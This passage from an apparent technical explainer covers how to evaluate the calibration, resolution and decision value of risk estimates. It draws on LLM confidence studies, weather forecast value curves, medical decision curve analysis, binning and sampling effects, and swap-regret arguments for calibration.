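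Recalibrating each combination separately also raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe signal from 0.086 to 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between combinations. Part of each signal's resolution may therefore reflect which test a question came from. If all three signals gain equally, the 0.032 difference between sampling agreement and stated confidence is unaffected, but each signal separates right answers from wrong ones within a single test less well than the table suggests.

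Stated confidence also failed a test of consistency across request formats, which required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair. The numbers and labels correlated at 0.126. A third format, which offered 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, correlated at 0.247 with the labels and −0.069 with the numbers. Measuring calibration in one format therefore tells an evaluator little about the others. Under the third format's scoring, a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds two thirds, yet models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

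The partly supported hypothesis was that probes become informative at an earlier layer of the network for factual questions than for mathematics. On average they did, but in nine of eleven factual combinations, a simple classifier using only the question's words did about as well as the probe at that layer. The early signal may come from the question's wording rather than from anything the model has computed about its answer.

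These are small models from 2024, all from one family, and the 842 questions come from only a third of the combinations. Sampling agreement also takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The study is good evidence that ECE and resolution can give conflicting results in practice, but weak evidence about how well a current frontier model states its confidence.

### Probes and stated confidence in reasoning models

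*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two newer models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-14B and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests, ten times per question. The probe read the model's internal state after the reasoning and just before the answer. Unlike the probe in the audit, it was trained to predict whether the answer was right, using about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. It was not trained on the other three tests. The results for Qwen3-14B follow.

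| Test (accuracy) | Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Stated | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Stated | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
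| SimpleQA (7%) | Stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The probe has better reliability and better resolution than the stated numbers in every test, and the same is true for Ministral. ECE and the Brier score both favor the probe here because nobody has recalibrated the stated numbers, which are badly overconfident and also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the difference in Brier score on the three new tests comes from reliability. On TriviaQA, more of it comes from resolution, which is about twice as high for the probe.

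Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare. The probe's lowest score on the four tests is 0.076, on SimpleQA, where it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The model gets so few of these questions right that uncertainty is only 0.061, and a forecaster who always stated the model's accuracy would have matched that figure and beaten the probe. On TriviaQA the probe scores slightly worse, at 0.081, but its resolution is 59% of the available uncertainty.

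The uncertainty also differs slightly between the two signals within a test, because the model did not always give a usable number. On NQ-open it gave one for only 72% of attempts. Xi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions for which every method had at least five valid scores out of ten, and again with missing scores set to zero. The probe still did better both times. Without this check, an evaluator could reward a system for giving no confidence score on the hardest questions.

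A signal with high overall resolution can still be poor at picking the best of several answers. Among attempts at the same question, the probe's ROC area was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. It mainly detects which questions the model can answer. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest probe score, Qwen3-14B was right 77.8% of the time, against 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions. The probe would be useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but much less useful for choosing among the model's answers.

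Reliability and resolution can also fail separately when the task changes. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe trained on trivia still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched the observed frequencies. In their main experiment, Xi and colleagues trained models to state the probe's probability themselves. This reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on the three new tests from 0.542 to 0.113. It also gives people who see only the model's text some of the benefit of the probe.

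### Evidence from larger models

Evidence on frontier models is thinner. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, including four of Anthropic's Claude models from late 2025, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model received only the question and returned a probability that the market would resolve to "yes". The study therefore measures forecasting, not whether a model can detect errors in its own answers.

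The researchers published the decomposition for Anthropic's Opus models. They reported separate figures for markets that resolved by the end of 2024, whose outcomes could have been in the models' training data, and for markets that resolved from the end of June 2025.

| Markets resolved | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
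| From the end of June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The Brier score improved on the newer markets, even though the model could no longer remember the answers. The improvement came from the uncertainty term, which fell by 0.018 because the outcomes of the newer markets were less evenly balanced. Resolution fell by 0.014 and reliability error by 0.011, which together made the score slightly worse. Someone who looked only at calibration would conclude that the model had become better at forecasting, but it had become more cautious and less informative. The differences are small, though, and the 95% intervals for the two periods overlap for both reliability and resolution.

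### How grouping changes the answer

Murphy's formula is exact when every case in a group has the same stated risk. Most systems produce many different values, so evaluators put similar ones into bins, and the results depend on how the bins are chosen. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, the probe's ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins, which looked clearly worse than stated confidence, but 0.034 with 10 bins, which was almost level with it.

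Wide bins can hide resolution completely. For example, if ten equal bins are used for the version of System B that states 3% and 2%, all 1,000 answers fall in the 0–10% bin and the measured resolution is zero, although the ROC area is still 0.833. This matters for serious errors, whose stated risks may all be below a few percent. Very narrow bins can overstate resolution. If every case has a different stated risk and its own bin, each bin's event frequency is either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score, regardless of how informative the stated risks are, as Prati and Johari point out.

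Binning also stops the three parts from adding up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the missing amount is the variance of the stated risks inside each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. If both of System B's original groups go into one bin, the average stated risk is 12.8% and the error rate is 10%, so reliability is 0.0008, resolution is zero and the three parts sum to 0.0908. Adding the variance inside the bin (0.0557) and subtracting the covariance term (0.0708) gives the actual Brier score of 0.0757. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three parts overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when they used few bins.

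"Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition" suggests counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to the width of the bins. Siegert's method of subtracting scores counts them as part of reliability instead. With either choice, the components add up to the full score again, but evaluators who choose differently will report different reliability and resolution for the same system, so they need to say which they used.

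*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows that the usual reliability diagrams are sensitive to the choice of bins. Diagrams of 92 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven bins. Putting the same number of forecasts in each bin often does not help.

Their alternative forms the groups from the data, assuming that the event does not become less frequent as the stated risk rises. The method sorts the cases by stated risk and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls. Suppose four answers have stated risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the second and fourth are wrong. The observed frequencies are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the method merges the middle two answers and gives each a risk of 50%. The relabelled risks are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The method then compares the scores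 of the original, relabelled and base-rate forecasts, as Siegert does, so the parts add up exactly and nobody has to choose the number of bins.

This method also handles signals that point the wrong way. With System B's labels swapped, the error rate falls as the stated risk rises, so the method merges everything into a single group at 10%. Resolution drops to zero, and the whole excess in the Brier score counts as miscalibration. However, the method understates the resolution of a signal with a useful but uneven pattern. If a system's errors were most common at stated risks near 50% and rare at both ends, merging groups would hide some of the difference in their error rates.

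### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated system will have a positive ECE in a finite test. If a group contains 50 answers with a true risk of 10%, the observed error rate will typically differ from 10% by three or four percentage points through chance. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so they do not cancel across groups. Chance differences between groups inflate the measured resolution in the same way.

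Xi and colleagues saw this when they checked their grading by hand. The probe's ECE was 0.015 on all 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 on ten random samples of 500, with the same probe and the same kind of question. The area under the ROC curve and the Brier score moved much less. A company that tests a system on 500 cases should therefore not compare its ECE with a published figure from 10,000.

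More data is the best remedy for sampling noise, but serious errors are often rare. Dimitriadis and colleagues add bands to their diagrams to show how far a calibrated system's curve would stray by chance in a sample of the same size. A curve inside the bands is no evidence of miscalibration, but in a small sample it is only weak evidence of calibration. The standard bands treat the cases as independent, which is doubtful when an AI system repeats one mistake across many similar questions.

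### Which base rate to compare with

Resolution measures distance from the base rate, so someone has to decide whose questions the base rate is calculated from. In the earlier example of a system that errs on 3% of arithmetic questions, 30% of legal ones and 10% overall, about 741 of the 1,000 questions must be arithmetic and 259 legal. A program that recognised the subject and stated 3% or 30% accordingly would be perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 0.014, more than half of System B's. It would not help a lawyer who asks only legal questions, because it would state 30% for all of them.

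Siegert argues that the overall base rate is often a poor reference for this reason, and that the reference should be the forecast people would use without the system. In his example of European summer temperatures, switching the reference from the long-term average to a forecast based on the previous year cut the resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin on a related score. For the lawyer, the reference would be the 30% error rate on legal questions, and the subject-recognising program has no resolution relative to that rate.

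## Drawing and reading the value curve

Reliability and resolution are averages over all of a system's cases, and neither measures how much a particular user would save by acting on the stated risks. Meteorologists show that saving with a *value curve*, which plots a forecast's benefit against the user's cost-loss ratio, so each point stands for a different user.

### Relative value

A user who knows only the base rate, b, has two sensible policies. Taking the precaution every time costs C per case, and never taking it costs bL per case on average, so this user pays the smaller of C and bL. A user with a perfect forecast would take the precaution only when the event was coming and would pay bC. *Relative value*, V, is the share of the difference between these two expenses that a real forecast saves:

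V = (base-rate expense − forecast expense) / (base-rate expense − perfect-forecast expense)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast no better than knowing the base rate has a value of 0. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give a hypothetical example: if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with an average value of 0.2 would save €20 billion. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) point out in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* that value has no lower limit. A negative value means the user would have spent less by ignoring the forecast and following the better of the two fixed policies.

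For a yes/no forecast, V depends on the forecast through only two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of events that the forecast flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-events that it flags. Let α stand for C/L, and count every expense as a fraction of L. The user pays α for each hit and each false alarm, and 1 for each miss, so

forecast expense = α[bH + (1 − b)F] + b(1 − H)

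Putting this into the definition gives the formula that Richardson uses:

V = [min(α, b) − α(1 − b)F + b(1 − α)H − b] / [min(α, b) − αb]

The formula is easier to read in two halves:

if α ≤ b, V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × b/(1 − b) × (1 − α)/α

if α ≥ b, V = H − F × (1 − b)/b × α/(1 − α)

Value rises until α reaches the base rate, then falls. Without a forecast, users whose α is below the base rate would take the precaution every time. A forecast saves them unnecessary precautions but exposes them to misses, which hurt more as α gets smaller. Users whose α is above the base rate would otherwise do nothing, so a forecast helps them by catching events and hurts them through false alarms, which weigh more as α gets larger.

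At α = b, both halves reduce to H − F. A user at this point gains the most because always acting and never acting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help them choose. Meteorologists call H − F the Peirce skill score, and medical researchers call it the Youden index.

### Values for Systems A and B

System A's user always follows one of the two base-rate policies, so its value is 0 for everyone.

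A user of System B whose ratio is between 0.01 and 0.6 reviews the 200 flagged answers. Within that range, the system works like a yes/no forecast with H = 0.8 and F = 0.133, the same rates as on its ROC curve. Its value peaks at 0.67 when the user's ratio is 0.1. The table shows expenses per 1,000 answers, in units of one review.

| Cost-loss ratio | Cost of one error | Base-rate policy | Base-rate expense | Expense with B | Perfect forecast | Value of B |
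|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | Review all | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Either | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Release all | 333 | 267 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Release all | 200 | 240 | 100 | −0.40 |

The user at 0.02 loses money because System B's risk estimates are slightly too low. For 800 answers, the estimated risk is 1%, which is below the user's 2% threshold, so the user releases them all. This saves 800 reviews, but 2.5% of those answers are wrong, and the 20 errors cost as much as 1,000 reviews. If the estimate had been 2.5%, this user would have reviewed everything and lost nothing compared with the base-rate policy.

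The gap between 1% and 2.5% adds only 0.012 to System B's ECE of 0.052. The rest comes from the flagged answers, which this user would review whether their stated risk was 40% or 60%. A developer trying to lower the ECE would probably start with the flagged answers and might leave the harmful error in place.

The user at 0.5 has the opposite problem, because an overstated risk leads them to order unnecessary reviews. The same overstatement doesn't harm the user at 0.3, because 40% and 60% are both above their threshold. A calibration error changes a decision only when the stated risk and the true risk fall on different sides of the user's threshold.

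*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a general rule for spotting such harm. Using a prediction is worse than never acting if the event rate among flagged cases is below the user's threshold, and worse than always acting if the event rate among unflagged cases is above it. System B's event rate is 40% among flagged cases, so using it is worse than never acting at a threshold of 50%. Its rate among unflagged cases is 2.5%, so using it is worse than always acting at a threshold of 2%. The forecast therefore has positive value for thresholds between 0.025 and 0.4. The width of this range, 0.375, is the Clayton skill score, another established measure of forecast quality.

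Overstated risks tend to harm users with high thresholds, and understated risks tend to harm users with low ones. People who face serious errors usually have low thresholds, so they should worry most about small stated risks that are lower than the true risk.

A strong argument for calibration is that if a system is calibrated at every risk it states, anyone who acts on those risks at face value will, on average, do at least as well as the base-rate policy. High resolution does not guarantee this. Hoessly adds that calibration is sufficient for this protection but not necessary. A system that states 80% and 20% when the true risks are 90% and 10% is miscalibrated, yet it leaves nobody worse off than the base-rate policy would, whatever their threshold.

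The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. In Hoessly's example, a model assigns a risk of 80% to half of 100 patients and 20% to the other half, and both figures are right on average. But the true risk is 40% for the ten men in the high-risk group and 60% for the ten women in the low-risk group. With a treatment threshold of 50%, these men get treatment they should not have, and these women miss treatment they need.

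### Potential and face-value curves

The values above assume that users act when the stated risk exceeds C/L. Many published curves instead show *potential value*, for which the evaluator chooses the threshold that gives each user the highest value on the test data.

| Cost-loss ratio | Answers B's user reviews at face value | Face-value curve | Potential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | All | 0 | 0 |
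| 0.01 to 0.025 | Flagged | Rises from −1.33 to 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 to 0.1 | Flagged | Rises from 0 to 0.67 | Same |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Flagged | Falls from 0.67 to 0 | Same |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Flagged | Falls from 0 to −1.00 | 0 |
| Above 0.6 | None | 0 | 0 |

For the user at 0.02, the evaluator's search finds that reviewing every answer is better than reviewing only the flagged ones, so the potential curve shows 0 instead of −0.22. A real user who sees "1%" beside an answer has not done this search. Because the evaluator also tries always acting and never acting, potential value can never be negative, and a published potential curve cannot show that a system harms someone.

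The difference is much larger for the version of System B that states 3% for the flagged answers and 2% for the rest. It ranks the answers the same way, so its potential curve is unchanged, and a user at 0.05 has a potential value of 0.44. If that user takes the stated risks at face value, they release everything, because both risks are below 5%. The 100 errors cost as much as 2,000 reviews, while reviewing everything would have cost only 1,000, so the face-value figure is −1.11.

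Potential value is still worth knowing because it measures what users could gain by learning from past records how the system's numbers relate to real error rates. Resolution plays a similar role for the Brier score. But *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, warns that users may not achieve this value. They have to choose a threshold from past cases, which may be too few, and conditions may change before they apply it.

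Zhu and colleagues tested a US weather forecasting system more realistically. They corrected its probabilities using records from February 1999, then measured the value of its forecasts from April to June. They note that some earlier studies chose the best thresholds on the same forecasts they were evaluating, which amounts to assuming perfect calibration.

Another way to look for harm at face value is to compare the expense users expect with the actual expense. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) calls this difference the cost gap. For weather-dependent decisions, it calculates the gap for each forecast before averaging, because averages can conceal poor individual forecasts. System B's user at 0.02 would expect eight errors among the unflagged answers and a total expense of 600 reviews, but the actual total is 1,200.

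### Single forecasts and ensembles

Richardson applied the value curve to forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. The share of these forecasts in which an event happens serves as the event's probability. He compared the ensemble with a single forecast from the same system, which gives only a yes or a no.

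The event was more than 1 mm of rain in a day, forecast five days ahead, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The single forecast gave users with ratios around 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it gave users below 0.2 or above 0.6 nothing. The ensemble was worth more to every user and had positive value over a much wider range of ratios. These were potential values, which assume that each user chooses the best threshold. Richardson also drew curves for fixed thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, and none of them served all users well. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* reports that the ensemble had the same advantage for temperature a week ahead in the winter of 2021–22.

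Zhu and colleagues ran the single forecast at a higher resolution, so that it used about as much computation as their 14-member ensemble. One day ahead, the single forecast was worth more than the ensemble to users with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. From five days ahead, virtually all users did better with the ensemble. According to Zhu and colleagues, the ensemble has an advantage because it offers many thresholds to choose from and distinguishes days when the weather is predictable from days when it is not.

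An AI product that only marks some answers as "may contain errors" has the same limitation as the single forecast. A user whose ratio is far from the developer's threshold may get no value from the warnings, even if the underlying estimates are good.

Richardson's results for heavy rain show that two scores can differ widely for the same forecasts. More than 20 mm fell in a day in only about 2% of cases. The ensemble's Brier skill score, which is its proportional improvement on the Brier score of a base-rate forecast, was 0.06. Its ROC skill score, which rescales the area under the ROC curve so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, was 0.65.

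The value curve explains why the two scores disagree. Value peaked at about 0.6 for users with very low ratios, but there was little or none across most of the range from 0 to 1. The Brier skill score reflects savings across users spread evenly over that range, while the ROC skill score stays close to the peak value. System B shows the same pattern, with a Brier skill score of 0.16 and a ROC skill score of 0.67, equal to its peak value. Someone deciding whether to protect an orchard or evacuate a campsite would be wrong to dismiss the heavy-rain forecasts because their Brier skill score is 0.06, and a user with a ratio of 0.5 would be wrong to rely on them because their ROC skill score is 0.65.

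### Value curves for AI weather models

Developers of AI weather models now use these curves to compare their systems with conventional ones. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind against ECMWF's. It included relative value because people often prepare for extreme weather even when its probability is low, and the Brier score gives a lot of weight to probability thresholds that hardly matter for those decisions.

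One test used one-day-ahead forecasts of heatwaves so severe that they occur about once in seven years. For a user with a ratio of 0.05, GenCast had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's ensemble. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, its value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five days. These figures are relative, so the largest percentage increase may not bring the largest saving. For example, doubling a value from 0.1 to 0.2 saves less than raising it by a third from 0.6 to 0.8.

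All of these are potential values, as Price and colleagues explain in their appendix. They also found that GenCast was generally well calibrated, which makes a large loss of value less likely when users take its probabilities at face value. But their calibration checks covered whole weather variables, such as temperature, and did not test whether once-in-seven-years heatwaves occur 5% of the time when GenCast gives them a 5% chance.

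In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) instead took the probabilities at face value, so users took the precaution whenever the issued probability was at least C/L. They started with Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into a single forecast, and added random variation to produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts. Their events were values in the highest or lowest tenth of the local climate record, so the base rate was about 10%, as it is for Systems A and B.

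One day ahead, the single forecast had positive value for ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. By day ten, the peak value was 0.07 for the single forecast and 0.32 for the ensemble. These figures exclude any value that users could gain only by correcting the ensemble's probabilities. The ensemble still had considerably less probabilistic skill than ECMWF's ensemble.

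The forecast with the higher peak value can still be worse at some ratios, because value curves can cross. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the new ensemble had a peak value of 0.34, against 0.23 for the single forecast. But the ensemble had positive value only for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the single forecast had positive value from 0.08 to 0.28. A wind-farm operator with a ratio of 0.27 would have done better with the single forecast.

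Other recent papers differ in which method they use. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that its curve shows the maximum potential value rather than the value of a threshold fixed in advance. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers extreme rain over the next six hours, also reports the best threshold for each ratio. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses each ratio as the decision threshold, and its models provided little or no value for several types of event at ratios below 0.01. Two curves with identically labelled axes can therefore measure different things, so a reader has to check how each paper chose its thresholds.

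### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use a close relative of the value curve called *decision curve analysis*, which dates from 2006. It plots the *net benefit* of a prediction model against the threshold, t, at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference" to make the plot easier to understand. For n patients,

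net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

The threshold t equals the cost-loss ratio. At t = 10%, false positives have a weight of 1/9, so catching one error offsets nine unnecessary reviews. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes net benefit as the effective fraction of true positives. System B's net benefit at this threshold is 0.08 − 0.12/9 = 0.067, which is equivalent to catching 67 errors per 1,000 answers with no unnecessary reviews.

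Researchers compare the model with treating everyone and treating nobody, which are the two base-rate policies. Let R be the higher of their net benefits. Relative value is then

V = (net benefit − R) / (b − R)

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 and is the better fixed policy when t is above the base rate. In that case, V is net benefit divided by the base rate, which medical researchers call standardised net benefit. Both traditions go back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed H − F in 1884 in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* also traces the net benefit formula to him.

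A decision curve uses t both to weigh mistakes and to decide whom to treat, so it is a face-value curve and can show harm. At t = 2%, System B has a net benefit of 0.078, below the 0.082 from reviewing everything. At t = 50%, its net benefit is −0.04, below the 0 from releasing everything.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends that every evaluation report four things: the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, the distribution of stated risks for patients with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve. It argues that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model in practice, because neither accounts for the consequences of mistakes.

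One worked example uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 had cancer. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the risk is at least 10%. At that threshold, the model selected 578 women for the more extensive surgery and missed 20 cancers. Its net benefit was 0.44 out of a maximum of 0.49, but giving everyone that surgery would have achieved 0.43. The relative value is therefore about 0.25, even though the area under the ROC curve was 0.91.

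ADNEX also shows the difference between face value and potential value. It underestimated risk in this group, which had 23% more cancers than it predicted. For the same costs, Van Calster and colleagues found that total cost was lowest when doctors operated at a stated risk of 6% instead of 10%. They advise against picking the threshold that maximises H − F, because this assumes that the user's ratio equals the base rate. The base rate here is 49%, while clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%.

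Medical studies do not always follow this advice. Hoessly notes that recent reporting guidelines recommend or at least mention decision curves. But the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that decision curves are still uncommon in research on machine learning for cardiac surgery. In a large comparison that did include them, machine learning had a modest advantage over an established risk score.

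Decision curves also have a limited scope. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends them when a predicted risk leads to a clearly specified action, such as a further test or a referral. For other work, it suggests measures such as expert evaluation and users' ability to trace the evidence. A value curve would suit an AI agent that decides whether to send a scan to a radiologist. It would suit one that summarizes a patient's history only if the evaluator first defined an error and a precaution against it.

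### Comparing systems with different error rates

When two AI systems answer the same questions, the one with the higher relative value can be the worse choice. Relative value depends on the base rate, which here is how often a system is wrong, and this differs between systems because they make different errors. Competing weather forecasts share a base rate because they predict the same weather.

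Suppose a third system gets only 10 of the 1,000 answers wrong and always states a risk of 1%. Its relative value is 0 for everyone. A user with a ratio of 0.1 would release all its answers, and the 10 errors would be a loss equal to 100 reviews. With System B, the same user's loss would equal 400 reviews, yet System B has the higher relative value, 0.67. Net benefit has the same problem because it credits System B for catching errors that the third system never makes.

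Relative value measures how useful a system's stated risks are, given the errors it makes. An evaluator choosing between systems should also report the total expense per case, including the expense of uncaught errors. The usual debate in medicine is slightly different and concerns whether to standardise net benefit. According to Van Calster and colleagues, doing so makes studies with different disease rates easier to compare, but decision scientists object that the disease rate is an important part of a model's usefulness.

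### Plotting the curve with sampling error

An evaluator with a set of test cases can draw a value curve as follows.

1. Define the event and the precaution, and choose a plausible range of cost-loss ratios before looking at the results.
2. For each ratio, assume that the user acts whenever the stated risk is at least C/L. Count the hits, false alarms and misses.
3. Calculate the base-rate, forecast and perfect-forecast expenses, then V. Keep negative values on the plot. A logarithmic horizontal axis helps if the important ratios are small.
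4. Add the potential curve in a different style. If it is well above the face-value curve, users would gain by correcting the stated risks. Choosing thresholds on one part of the data and testing them on another avoids flattering the system.
5. Draw a new sample of cases at random, with replacement, and recalculate the curve. Repeat this thousands of times and shade the middle 95% of the results at each ratio.
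6. To compare two systems, use the same resampled cases for both and plot the difference between their values.

The resampling should keep related cases together. Weather on consecutive days is similar, so Price and colleagues resampled blocks of consecutive forecasts 10,000 times, and Almeida and colleagues did much the same 5,000 times. For an AI system, a block might contain all the questions about one contract or all the steps of one task. Treating such cases as independent would make the shaded band too narrow.

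The band can be very wide at low ratios. If System B's 1,000 answers were independent samples from a much larger set, the 95% interval for its value would be roughly 0.55 to 0.75 at a ratio of 0.1, and −0.7 to −0.1 at 0.5. At 0.02, the interval would be about −0.7 to 0.2, because the result depends almost entirely on the 20 errors in the unflagged group, and each error counts as much as 50 reviews. Showing that a user at this ratio is worse off would take nearly 5,000 answers with the same error rates.

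A calibration check would detect the problem sooner. If the stated 1% were accurate, 20 or more errors among 800 answers would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. If the true rate were 2%, this user's threshold, that many errors would occur nearly one time in five. The 1,000 answers are therefore enough to show that the stated risk is too low, but not that the true risk is high enough to make this user's decision wrong.

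## Deciding whether recalibration is enough

*Recalibration* replaces each stated risk with the error rate observed in past answers that were given that risk. For System B, 60% becomes 40% and 1% becomes 2.5%. The method is easy to apply because it needs only old predictions and their outcomes, and it works even on a commercial model whose internals outsiders can't see. Whether it is enough depends on the user's cost-loss ratio and on how much the true risks vary among answers with the same stated risk.

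### Why calibration protects every user

Suppose a user reviews answers whenever the stated risk is above C/L, then looks back through the records. For each stated risk, they check whether the opposite action would have been cheaper. *Swap regret* is the average amount per answer that they could have saved by making all such changes. (Some papers count only changes to a whole action, such as releasing everything the user reviewed. For System B, both versions give the same result.)

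A user who acts on a calibrated forecast has no swap regret. If a group of answers has a stated risk r above C/L, the user reviews them at a cost of C each. Releasing them would cost more, an average of rL each, because calibration means that a fraction r of them are wrong. If r is below C/L, the user releases them, and the average cost of rL is less than C. The user therefore chose the best action for every stated risk.

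The converse also holds. If answers with a stated risk of r have a different error rate, f, a user whose C/L lies between r and f takes the wrong action on them and loses an average of |f − C/L| × L per answer. So a forecast is calibrated if and only if no user has swap regret, whatever their costs.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, trace this theorem to Foster and Vohra and apply it to decisions with any number of actions. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if each player in a repeated game makes calibrated forecasts of the other's next move and plays the best response, play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. This means neither player could gain by adopting a rule such as "play right whenever I would have played left".

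The theorem is the best argument for judging AI systems by calibration, since a developer rarely knows what every user stands to lose from a wrong decision. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet. That person should carry one when the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%, whether the forecast comes from a perfect model of the weather or is merely calibrated. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, divide the guarantee into "no regrets", the absence of swap regret, and "no surprises", meaning that users' average losses match what they expected from the forecast.

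However, a forecaster can provide these guarantees without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra also proved that a forecaster who chooses probabilities partly at random can become calibrated in the long run against any sequence of events, even one that an opponent picks. Without the randomness, the opponent could predict each forecast and keep the forecaster from ever becoming calibrated by making the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was above 50% and wet otherwise. Calibration therefore protects people from being misled by a forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecaster can tell risky cases from safe ones.

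### How much miscalibration costs

System B is miscalibrated, so some of its users have swap regret. The loss is very different from one user to another.

| Cost-loss ratio | Mistake caused by miscalibration | Swap regret per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Releases 800 answers that are cheaper to review | 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.02)L = 0.004L |
| 0.1 | None | 0 |
| 0.5 | Reviews 200 answers that are cheaper to release | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4)L = 0.02L |
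| Just below 0.6 | Reviews 200 answers that are cheaper to release | 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4)L = 0.04L |

The ECE is 0.052 for all four users, with 0.04 coming from the flagged answers and 0.012 from the others. Each figure is also the largest loss, in units of L, that its group can cause. ECE adds the two, but no user can suffer both losses, because one occurs only when the user's ratio is between 0.01 and 0.025 and the other only when it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

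Hu and Wu propose measuring miscalibration by the worst loss it could cause. Their *calibration decision loss*, or CDL, is the largest swap regret in any decision whose payoffs range from 0 to 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

For System B, this puts CDL between 0.003 and 0.104. Another of their results gives a tighter range. It implies that CDL is at least the largest swap regret of any cost-loss user, measured in units of L, and at most twice that amount, so System B's CDL is between 0.04 and 0.08.

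ECE can overstate the harm much more when a system uses many different probabilities. Hu and Wu construct an example of this, and a simpler one shows why. Suppose a system states risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 90%, all equally often, and the error rate is always ten percentage points higher than stated. The ECE is 0.10, but each user takes the wrong action only for the ten or so stated risks just below their own ratio, and nobody with a cost-loss decision loses more than about 0.006L per answer.

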